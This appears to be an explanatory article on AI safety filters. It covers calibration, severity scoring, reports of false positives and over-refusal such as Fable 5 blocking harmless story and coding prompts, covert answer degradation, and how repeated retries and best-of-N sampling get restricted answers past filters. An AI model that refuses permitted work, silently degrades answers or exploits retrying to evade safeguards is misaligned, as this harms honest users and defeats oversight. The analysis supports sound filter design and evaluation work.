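The hardest number to obtain is the prior. If a company reviews *n* requests from vetted users and finds none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, it would have to review about 300,000 requests and find no harmful ones, and it would have to recognise harm even when a request looked like ordinary research. A new programme with a few hundred members can't produce that evidence quickly, so its prior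 is mostly a judgement about how strict the entry checks are.

The example also assumes that *F* is the same in both groups, which is unlikely. Well-intentioned virologists often ask about viral proteins, so such a question is weaker evidence of bad intentions from a virologist than from a random member of the public. Using 20 for both groups would make the filter too strict with virologists. A virologist with bad intentions may write just like an honest colleague, in which case *F* is close to 1 and the classifier adds nothing to the identity check.

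A classifier score of 0.6 might correspond to a 60% chance of harm, or to 2%. To convert scores to probabilities, the provider has to calibrate them by collecting answers with similar scores and counting how many were harmful. Classifier tests often contain about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, but real traffic contains very few harmful ones, so a score calibrated on such a test will greatly overstate the chance of harm in real use.

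### Scores for different levels of strictness

The cost rule treats harm as something an answer either causes or doesn't. Providers also care about how severe the harm would be, and a filter with adjustable thresholds needs scores that rank mild content below severe content. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, found that many classifiers don't reliably produce such scores.

Researchers built a test of 4,000 items, half of them user prompts and half prompts with a model's answer. People checked and corrected labels that placed each item in one of five tiers, from benign to extreme. A strict filter should allow only the benign tier, a moderate one should also allow low-severity content, and a loose one should block only the top two tiers. For existing classifiers that give a safe-or-unsafe verdict, they converted the strength of that verdict into a score and tuned a threshold for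 each level of strictness.

Even after tuning, the classifier Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 83.0% on user prompts at the strict setting but only 67.1% at the loose one. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels learns to score how likely something is to break a rule, not how severe it is. It can give a mild insult the same score as a death threat, and then no threshold will separate the two.

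FlexGuard, the researchers' own classifier, gives a severity score from 0 to 100. A language model scored the training examples against an expert-written rubric. Its scores sometimes contradicted the examples' existing safe or unsafe labels, so the researchers rescaled the scores for safe examples to between 0 and 40 and those for unsafe examples to between 40 and 100. For instance, a score of 30 for an example labelled unsafe became 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58. They trained FlexGuard first to imitate the scores and explanations, and then with rewards for choosing the right category and scoring close to the target.

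An operator using FlexGuard can set cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose filtering, or tune them on a small set of labelled examples. On model answers, FlexGuard averaged 78.7% with the fixed cut-offs and 80.3% with tuned ones. This is a modest lead over the best competitor, the 2025 model GPT-5, which averaged 77.4% with written instructions for each level. The comparison with the same base model trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels is more convincing. That version averaged 64.6%, so most of the gain came from the graded scores and the training built around them.

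Ding and colleagues intended their method for whole platforms and tested it only in English. Applying it to individuals would be technically simple, since each user's profile could hold its own cut-off. But the cut-offs reflect only severity, and a severe subject can be safe with one user and dangerous with another, so a filter for dual-use content would still need the prior. The severity labels are also a poor basis for fine distinctions between users' cut-offs, because even after the adjustment, the language model that supplied them chose the same label as human annotators for about 65% of answers.

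### Training the model to stay away from the threshold

The methods described so far change only the filter. Ball and Haupt instead change the model that writes the answers, so that its answers are easier to filter. They argue that the common practice of training a model to avoid triggering the filter tends to produce answers that score just below the threshold, where a small error by the classifier flips the decision.

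Their argument can be illustrated with the earlier example, where a wrongful block has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 99 and the threshold is 1%. At a probability of 1%, showing and blocking the answer both have an expected loss of 0.99. At 0.1%, showing it has an expected loss of 0.099, and at 50%, blocking it has an expected loss of 0.5. Even a filter that always makes the better choice therefore has its highest expected loss at its threshold. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that if the value of showing an answer never rises with its score, and the value of blocking it never falls, the system performs worst where the two values are equal.

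Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards the model during training for answers far from the threshold on either side. If *t* is the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and *u* is a second model's rating of how useful the answer is, the reward is:

*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

An answer's score gets the same boost whether the answer is clearly safe or so clearly unsafe that the filter is sure to stop it. The researchers trained four small models on 7,880 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests, harmful questions and attempts to get past safeguards. GPT-4.1 then judged the combined output of each model and the filter. Harmfulness scores fell for all four models, including a drop from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness rose significantly for two models and didn't change significantly for the other two.

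The variations show how easily this can go wrong. When the researchers removed the usefulness rating from the reward, the larger models still performed acceptably, but the smallest began to refuse almost everything. With a weak classifier, harmfulness and helpfulness both fell, and in one case helpfulness fell sharply. In another version, the researchers rewarded answers for being more blatantly harmful when a classifier had marked the prompt as unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them. The filter missed some, and harmfulness rose for three of the four models. The main method carries the same risk when the classifier is confident but wrong.

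Boundary Guidance is also hard to combine with user-specific filtering, though Ball and Haupt did not test the combination. If the public's threshold is 0.5 and the vetted laboratory's is 0.9, the laboratory gains access only to answers scoring between the two. After training, 97% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the prompts meant to get past safeguards scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, up from 87%, so the looser threshold would release few additional answers. To use both methods, a provider would probably have to tell the model which threshold applied to the user and train it to avoid scores near that threshold.

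### What deployed filters cost honest users

The best-documented false positives come from Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company has repeatedly announced how much it reduced them. Anthropic deliberately made the launch filter broad. The filter had what the company calls a safety margin, a band of content that is very probably harmless but that the classifier blocks because it is close to dual-use material. The August 2026 rewrite narrowed this margin, and in Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

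If that figure reflects ordinary use, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch involved requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer. In September, Anthropic gave the same 85% figure only for harmless elementary requests. An 85% fall in all biology fallbacks is a stronger claim than an 85% fall in wrongful ones, and the two would match only if nearly all the fallbacks had been wrongful. Neither announcement gives the miss rate before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from letting more requests through.

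When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after withdrawing it in June, it added a cybersecurity classifier that, as the company acknowledged, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Those requests no longer trigger the filter, which helps users but doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate.

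Anthropic states in the new model's system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at hacking. The model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. As models become more capable, *C*(miss) rises and the threshold should fall, so a company can make its classifier more accurate and still block more harmless work.

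All these figures are Anthropic's own. Its launch figure for Fable 5 was the share of all sessions in which the safeguards triggered, so it counts correct flags as well as mistaken ones and includes people who never mention security. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner who misread it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and saw far more legitimate security prompts blocked in testing. The practitioner gave no count, so the complaint doesn't establish a false-positive rate either.

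An average over all sessions can also hide how many flagged users are honest. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 comes from someone with harmful aims, and the safeguards catch every such session but trigger in 5% of sessions overall. Then 49 of every 50 flagged sessions belong to honest users.

Some of those users look for alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Companies that lose customers this way have a commercial reason to reduce false positives. The harm from a miss falls mostly on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would set *C*(miss) too low.

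Outside tests that report both false positives and false negatives are more informative. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one for biology. OpenAI's model answered 99% of the safe prompts, a false positive rate of only 1%, but it refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best systems on the same test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining the model's own refusals with separate safeguards.

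### Tests for users under 18

Filters for teenagers need their own tests, because an answer that is acceptable for an adult can be one the filter should block for a 14-year-old. OpenAI first published such tests in August 2026, alongside an update to GPT-5.6.

The tests published with GPT-6 Astra in September cover six areas: sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods together with dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran them with the protections for minors on, using some of its hardest examples derived from real conversations, including deliberate attempts to get restricted content. Astra followed the standards for teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

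The examples are unusually hard, so a parent can't use the scores to estimate how often a teenager will see something unsuitable in normal use. The scores also apply only when the system already knows the user's age. They measure only whether the model follows the stricter rules, so they don't count cases where a teenager asks a sensible question about contraception or dieting and gets less help than she needs.

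## What is done with a flagged output

When an answer's score crosses the user's threshold, the system can discard the answer, cut or rewrite a passage, generate a new answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or warn the user and let them choose whether to read it. The option the system uses affects how much the user loses when the classifier is wrong and how much they learn about the filter.

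### Refusal

In a refusal, the system replaces the answer with a fixed message. The user loses the whole answer, including parts that no rule forbids, and learns only that something triggered the filter. In *Recourse for Reclamation* (2024), Chien, McKee and colleagues had volunteers chat about identity with Chinchilla, an early Google DeepMind language model whose answers passed through a filter for toxic language. Whenever the filter caught an answer, the volunteers saw a tag marking a safe response, followed by "I don't know". Some complained that the conversation got stuck on this message, and at least one tried to work out which questions would avoid it. Refusals about race and LGBT rights led one person to talk mostly about class instead.

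Classifiers of this kind have high false positive rates for African American English and for words that name identities, so one user can have many more answers refused than another with the same profile and threshold.

A refusal is more useful when it includes a reason. In Wybitul's framework, for instance, the user learns which credential would give access. A bare "I don't know" is unhelpful, and it is also untrue because the model did have an answer.

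A refusal reveals more if it comes after the answer has appeared on screen. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Anyone watching could read the answer and see which subject had triggered the filter. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, according to the article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity can pause a doubtful answer partway through, and a separate reasoning model then releases or withholds it. The user has to wait, but may still receive the answer if the classifier raised a false alarm.

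### A warning and a choice

Chien and colleagues compared the refusing filter with one that sometimes asks the user. Their algorithm has two thresholds and works as follows:

1. The program drops common words such as "the" from the model's draft and splits the rest into phrases of two and three words. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scores each phrase from 0 to 1, and the highest score counts as the score of the whole answer.
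2. If the score is below 0.35, the user sees the answer.
3. If the score is 0.7 or more, the user gets the default message and has no choice.
4. If the score is in between, the program names the two worst phrases and the categories they probably belong to, such as insult or profanity, and asks whether the user wants to see the answer.
5. If the user declines, the program withholds the answer and filters those phrases for the rest of the session.
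6. If the user accepts, the program shows the answer and asks how to treat similar ones. The user can exempt the phrases from future filtering, block them for the rest of the session, or postpone the decision.

This combines both kinds of filter in one product. The provider decides what happens to phrases that score above 0.7, and the user in effect decides for those between 0.35 and 0.7. The score is the probability that a phrase is offensive, so a middling score means that the classification is uncertain, and it makes sense to ask the reader. But the score doesn't measure severity, so an unmistakable but mild insult can score too high for a preview. Many of the classifiers that Ding and colleagues tested have the same weakness.

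The study recruited 30 volunteers from groups inside Google DeepMind that discuss responsible AI, and the researchers analysed data from 27 of them. Each volunteer talked with the chatbot for up to ten minutes under each filter, in random order. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the version with previews averaged 66.8 and the refusing version 58.9. Volunteers offered a preview chose to see the answer every time. When asked whether to adjust the filter for later messages, they said yes in 68.3% of cases, no in 14.5%, and postponed the decision in the rest.

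The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a choice, because the two versions also withheld different amounts. The refusing filter withheld everything that scored 0.35 or more. The volunteers accepted every preview, so the preview version worked much like a filter with a threshold of 0.7 and an extra click. It triggered 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 for the refusing version, and people may just have liked getting more answers. A third version with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would have tested this.

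The volunteers also felt less in control with the previews, which let them decide whether to see an answer but not change what it said. Their agreement that the chatbot let them modify its responses was 0.81 points lower on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that the previews raised expectations that the chatbot then failed to meet.

Letting users choose whether to view a flagged output makes sense when they are the ones at risk. It doesn't protect against someone who wants a virology protocol to hurt other people, because that person will choose to view it. If a preview shows the worst phrases, that person can also learn from it what to change.

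### Cutting and rewriting

Cutting a flagged passage preserves the rest of the answer but shows the user roughly what the classifier objected to. It can also make the remaining text misleading. For example, a filter that cuts passages about toxic gases from cleaning advice might remove the warning not to mix bleach with ammonia. Rewriting the passage leaves no visible gap, so the user may not notice that anything is missing.

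Some evidence on how people react to such changes comes from work on social media posts rather than chatbot answers. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built a browser extension called DIY-MOD that edits Reddit posts before they appear on the user's screen and leaves them unchanged for everyone else. Users describe what they want to avoid in their own words. One man recovering from binge eating wanted to see photos of his friends at restaurants without seeing the food.

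DIY-MOD can blur part of a picture, cover it, erase an object and fill in the background, replace the object with something harmless, or redraw the scene as a painting. It can also blur, rewrite or cover text. A language model picks the most promising edits, usually three, and the system produces them all. The model then scores each result on how smooth it looks, how much of the meaning survives and how well it should protect this user. It subtracts points for edits in bad taste, such as a cartoon version of a war photograph. The user sees the edit with the highest score.

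The researchers first interviewed 12 people about ordinary content that distresses them, such as pregnancy announcements after a miscarriage. Next, 15 Reddit users browsed their own feeds with the extension in sessions of about an hour. Twelve of them returned to compare pairs of edited posts chosen to match their sensitivities. Each pair contained the system's top-ranked version and one of its next four. Participants preferred the top-ranked version 79.1% of the time for text and 63% of the time for images, where guessing would give 50%.

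Their comments help explain why some edits fail. Blurring often made people curious, and one said that blurred text "makes me want to know more". Even a seamless removal bothered one participant, who felt that something was being hidden and began to imagine it. Edits worked better when they gave people enough information to stop thinking about the subject, such as a label explaining why a picture was covered.

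The best edit also depended on why someone was reading. One woman wanted a random photo of animal cruelty completely covered, but she preferred a painted version of a similar photo in a news story she was following. A user profile that records only her sensitivity to animal cruelty would treat both photos the same.

The researchers also checked a sample of edits by hand. All the text edits and about 89% of the image edits succeeded, but about 7% of the altered images hid something the user had not asked to avoid. Participants said the tool gave them more control, but the browsing study had no control group, and some people saw few posts that matched their filters.

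These findings apply only partly to chatbots. A Reddit user who sees a clumsy edit can click through to the original post, but a chatbot user usually can't see the original output. People also often ask a chatbot for something exact, such as a dose or a line of code, and a smooth rewrite that changes one detail could do more harm than a refusal. Rewriting also works poorly for dual-use content, because it can't remove the danger from a protocol without removing what a legitimate researcher needs.

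### Drawing a new answer

A system can also discard a flagged draft and have the model write another, repeating this until a draft passes. The user sees an ordinary answer after a delay and learns almost nothing about the filter. But each new draft adds to the risk that the filter will miss something harmful.

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful drafts that the filter misses, and *f* the share of acceptable drafts that it wrongly flags. If the system draws only once and refuses when the draft fails, the user sees harmful text with probability *am*. If it redraws until something passes, the probability is the harmful share of all the drafts that pass:

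*am* / [*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a request produces harmful drafts 90% of the time, and the filter misses 2% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the system draws only one draft, the user sees harmful text 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of the time. Acceptable text passes 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, so 11.3% of drafts pass. If the system instead redraws until a draft passes, the user sees harmful text 1.8 / 11.3 ≈ 16% of the time. That is almost nine times as often, because it takes almost nine drafts on average to get one past the filter.

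The calculation assumes that the filter's errors on different drafts are independent. At the other extreme, the filter might miss every harmful draft for 2% of such requests and catch every harmful draft for the rest. Redrawing would then leave the risk at about 1.8%. Real filters probably fall between these extremes, and a provider would have to measure where its own filter falls.

For ordinary requests, redrawing adds little risk. If only 1% of drafts are harmful, the chance of showing harmful text is about 0.02% with or without redrawing. The system doesn't know in advance which kind of request it has, but each flag makes the risky kind more likely. Suppose 1 request in 100 is the risky kind from the example and the other 99 are ordinary. After one flagged draft, the chance that the request is risky rises from 1% to about 13%, and after a second it is about 69%. Redrawing once and then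 refusing would therefore let many honest users get an answer after the filter wrongly flagged their first draft, while limiting how many drafts a risky request gets. With at most two drafts, the system shows harmful text for the risky request in the example about 3.4% of the time.

The extra drafts may not help the user much. If 90% of drafts are harmful, many of the acceptable ones are probably the model's own refusals, which the system could have given immediately. The provider's limit on automatic redraws also doesn't stop users from redrawing with a retry button.

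### Fallback to another model

A fallback to a less capable model usually costs honest users less than a refusal would. Anthropic uses this for several models, and the model that answers depends on both the subject and the model the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the company's similar page for Fable describe the following routes:

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier language models |
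|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

The routes depend on the models' abilities. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research projects that could lead to significant risk, so biology questions to Opus 5 don't trigger a fallback. It judged Opus 5.5 more capable and gave it biology classifiers like Fable's. The restrictions in the last column cover narrow technical work, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips, and shouldn't affect most people who build or study AI. The same kinds of cybersecurity request, such as penetration testing, are flagged on Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5 are blocked without a fallback.

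After a flag, the system runs the request again on the weaker model in the same conversation. The user sees the notice and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. If the classifier stops the stronger model partway through, the user has already received part of its answer, and the fallback can't undo anything that part revealed.

The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation, so one false positive can affect many harmless follow-up questions unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the filter again, because the classifiers read the earlier messages along with the new one. Anthropic advises editing the flagged message first. The weaker model may also refuse the request, because it has its own safeguards.

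The fallback isn't automatic for developers who use these models through Anthropic's programming interface. Until they set it up, their software receives a response marked as successful when an answer is blocked, with a reason for stopping. Software that doesn't check the reason could treat the blocked answer as empty or unfinished, and its users might never learn about the filter.

Anthropic is also using what it calls trust signals about accounts to reduce false positives, so two people could ask the same question and get answers from different models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same fallback in the company's newer flagship for many cybersecurity and biology queries.

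OpenAI used fallback in its programming tool Codex in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when automated monitors found signs of suspicious cyber activity, the system rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases, so that fewer people would need to verify their identity.

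OpenAI began notifying users only after the rerouting had started. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add it to the other versions within days. Until then, users of the other versions could find the model's name in the request logs if they worked through the API. Those who didn't check might have thought that GPT-5.3-Codex was performing worse than usual.

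### Visible and silent alteration

Anthropic went further with the first version of Fable 5 in June 2026 and weakened some answers without telling the user. The safeguard targeted requests about building frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure. The original text of the system card, which the blogger Willison (2026) quoted, names three possible methods: changing the model's instructions, adjusting its internal activity while it writes, and making small changes to its trained parameters. These methods change how the model writes an answer rather than filter a finished one, but the user still gets a worse answer because of what they asked.

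Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that scientists using AI to study diseases would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

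Anthropic soon apologised, made the safeguard visible, and sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes in its changelog that an earlier edition described the first version of the safeguard. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes the company's argument for secrecy in full. The company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. A silent one can target a narrower set of requests and so produce very few false positives. The argument has some merit. A notice tells attackers when they have triggered the safeguard, so a provider may need a wider safety margin, which blocks more honest users.

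However, a silent false positive harms the user more than a visible one. Someone who sees a notice can ask a colleague or use another model, while someone who gets secretly weakened code may spend days trying to find out why it performs badly. If silence reduces false positives from five to one, it benefits honest users only when the one silent error does less harm than five visible ones. In the cost rule from the previous section, a silent alteration raises *C*(block), which calls for a higher threshold.

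Altering outputs without telling users also makes the filter's errors harder to find. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests to help improve its classifiers, but users can't report an alteration they don't know about. Users who learn that answers are sometimes weakened silently also have reason to suspect it whenever an answer is poor, so the damage to trust extends well beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected.

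People want visible changes even in filters they set for themselves. DIY-MOD puts a small badge on every post it edits, and participants in the browsing study considered the badges essential for telling real posts from edited ones. One said the badges built trust even when an edit failed. But some people Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed reasonably worried that a visible edit would draw their attention to what they feared. A silent edit seems acceptable if the user has asked for it in advance and can turn it off. Users of Fable 5 had not asked for silent edits and could not turn them off.

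Ball and Hackemann object more broadly that the techniques companies use to make models safe also serve censors. A filter can block an account of the Tiananmen Square massacre in the same way it blocks instructions for making a bomb, and a more accurate classifier improves both uses. They call withholding information censorship and distorting it manipulation, which often goes unnoticed. Output filters and hidden instructions require less access and expertise than retraining a model, and their owners can change or remove them within moments. Yi-large's disappearing answer is one of their examples, though they only presume that a filter caused it.

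They count a restriction as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. Anthropic's first safeguard was clearly hidden from users, but it is less clear whether it served private interests. Anthropic argued that the safeguard avoided accelerating those most willing to break the company's terms, which already banned using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, countered that Anthropic was still using its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

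Ball and Hackemann consider two reasons their warning might be exaggerated. Governments that want to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in liberal democracies can protect free speech. But a filter can go unnoticed in a way that a ban cannot. Legal protection also depends on courts that can enforce the law against a company, and Ball and Hackemann note that in the United States the First Amendment might even protect private companies that manipulate their own models.

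They don't want to stop safety research. They propose that companies disclose their policies and training methods, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers develop standard tests for suppressed information that work without a company's cooperation. They also want enough competing models for people to have alternatives. A visible notice would help with all of this, though it doesn't make a restriction legitimate. Yi-large's refusal was still a restriction, but readers could see it, so they could report it and look for the answer elsewhere.

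User-specific filtering makes silent alteration harder for outsiders to detect. A journalist with an ordinary account can find out what a filter hides if everyone gets the same one. But if the filter depends on the user's profile, the journalist may get a full answer while a dissident or a competitor gets a weakened one, and neither has any reason to compare answers. Auditors would need test accounts with many profiles, and some profile details, such as a verified employer or years of past conversations, are hard to reproduce.

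## Rewinding and retrying

When users can see that a filter has acted, they can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. Chat products let everyone do this, usually with a retry button and an option to edit earlier messages, because people often want another answer for reasons unrelated to filtering. Retrying is also the standard remedy for a false positive, and Anthropic tells users of its Opus models that editing the earlier message first often helps.

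### What changes when a user goes back

Rewinding gives the user a new random draw from the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model should always pick the most likely word, but answers can still vary. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic models ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5%. So a provider can't count on a low temperature to stop users from getting different answers by retrying.

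Rewinding also removes the flagged message from the conversation, so it can't trigger the filter again. This helps an honest user whose wording set off the filter by accident, but it also lets a user with harmful aims erase evidence that might have made the filter stricter.

Retrying an unchanged request helps only against a check on the model's output. A check on the request receives the same text each time, so it will probably give the same result. Suppose such a check wrongly allows 10% of restricted requests and always gives the same result for the same text. Someone who retries without editing can then succeed with at most 10% of those requests, however often they try.

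### The repeated-try formula

Let *p* be the probability that one try produces a miss, so that restricted content reaches the user. If the tries are independent, the probability that the filter stops all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one miss is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of restricted answers and each try is independent, a user who keeps retrying has about a 63% chance of getting at least one restricted answer within 100 tries, and about a 95% chance within 300.

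A stricter threshold lowers *p*, but users can make up for it by retrying more. If the provider reduces *p* to 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss in 100 tries falls to about 10%, but it is back at 63% after 1,000 tries.

### The same average with correlated errors

The 1% might also be an average over requests that differ greatly. Suppose 2% of restricted requests get past the filter half the time and the other 98% never do. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries succeed for only about 2% of requests, almost all of them within the first ten tries. In this case the filter's errors are correlated, meaning that if it has stopped a request once, it will probably stop it again.

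Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out the mathematics for the general case. Each request follows the formula with its own *p*, so the share of requests with at least one miss is:

1 − average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This share never exceeds what the simple formula gives for the average *p*, and it is lower whenever requests differ in *p* and there is more than one try. In data on mathematics problems and harmful requests, the simple formula fitted individual items well. The average over items usually rose much more slowly, because a few items with tiny chances of success kept failing over very many tries.

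*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how *p* varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The table compares three made-up filters, all with an average miss rate of 1% per try. In the middle column, *p* follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so most requests almost never pass and a few pass fairly often.

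| Tries per request | Every request passes 1% of the time | Chances vary smoothly across requests | 2% pass half the time, 98% never pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 2% |
| 300 | 95% | 29% | 2% |

A test with one try per request would give all three filters the same score. In the middle case, extra tries keep working, but each one helps less than the last. For large *n*, the share of requests that have never passed after *n* tries falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 0.1, doubling the number of tries reduces that share by only about 7%.

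### What happens in repeated tests

The best evidence on which column is most realistic comes from tests of models' own refusals, without a separate output filter. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. Each model answered each prompt five times, then another 150 times in a separate run.

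In the longer run, unsafe answers were heavily concentrated in a minority of prompts. Google's Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe answers 0.63% of the time. If every prompt had carried that same risk, about 61% of prompts would have produced at least one unsafe answer in 150 draws, but only 290 (5%) did. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 7.54% of the time. With equal risk, practically every prompt would have produced at least one, but only 27% did.

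But they weren't as concentrated as in the last column of the table. If the failing prompts had failed half the time, five draws would have exposed 97% of them. The five-draw run exposed only about half of the prompts that failed in the longer run for Qwen, and only about a quarter for Gemma. Many prompts fail only rarely, as in the middle column.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar mixture of consistent and varying answers in four small open models. He gave each model 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws), and sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of prompts got the same kind of answer every time. Even at temperature zero, the kind of answer changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, though some of those changes came from the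 model that judged the answers.

The unstable prompts were mostly about subjects where the rules are unclear. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fell into the same category. 89% of the copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. He sorted the prompts into subjects by keyword, so the grouping is rough. If output filters behave the same way, retrying would work best on answers that score close to the user's threshold.

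Concentrated failures can still add up to a serious risk. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, on 50 undisguised harmful requests. In the main test, with one answer per request, no answer counted as a failure. With 100 answers to each of the same requests, half of the requests produced at least one answer that the paper's most demanding automated judge rated harmful. Both results would be unsurprising if each try had about a 0.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, since a single round of 50 answers could easily include none.

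Repeated runs also expose more failures in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports that the share of test configurations with at least one unsafe outcome rose for every model as the number of runs increased, but by less each time. The shrinking increases do not show whether errors are correlated, because independent errors would produce them too.

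There is much less evidence from a deployed filter, and it concerns false positives. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested how well AI models help design interactive stories. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four of the benchmark's harmless prompts as dangerous cybersecurity content, and kept refusing them over several attempts. One was about the course of a story, one about game rules and two about puzzles. Elsewhere in the benchmark, repeating a refused prompt sometimes worked. The paper doesn't count the attempts, so it gives no rate, but it shows that some false positives persist when a prompt is retried.

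Correlated errors make a filter harder to get past by retrying, but this also affects honest users whose requests are wrongly flagged. If a filter wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests independently on each attempt, one retry would work for 95% of the people affected. If it always flags the same 5%, retrying the same request never works, and those users need to edit the message or get the provider to correct the classifier.

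### How judging many answers inflates the failure count

Testing thousands of prompts 100 times each produces far more text than people can read, so researchers usually have another model judge the answers. The judge's errors accumulate like the filter's. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. A request that produces 100 harmless answers then has a 63% chance of being counted as a failure.

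In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, the share counted as failures on the same 50 requests, with 100 answers each, was 100%, 80% or 50% depending on the automated judge. The 100% came from a crude rule that counted any answer as a failure unless it contained one of a list of refusal phrases, even if the answer was incoherent. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated about 42%.

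Judge errors probably affect the AIRBench results as well. One of the researchers rescored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and disagreed with about a fifth of those the judge had marked as failures. Some of the prompts that failed only in the longer run may therefore be false alarms. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would make about 14% of completely safe prompts look unsafe at least once in 150 draws. Gemma's total was 5%, so its judge's false alarms must have been rarer than 1 in 1,000 or concentrated in a few prompts.

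One remedy is to have the judge assess each result several times. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the measured success rates of attacks on a model's safeguards fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attribute it to randomness in the judge.

They conclude that a single verdict overstates success, but requiring ten out of ten can understate it. If a judge correctly labels a harmful answer 90% of the time, the answer has only a 35% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. A majority vote would be a fairer compromise. Setting the judge's temperature to zero avoids the inconsistency, but the judge can then repeat the same mistake every time.

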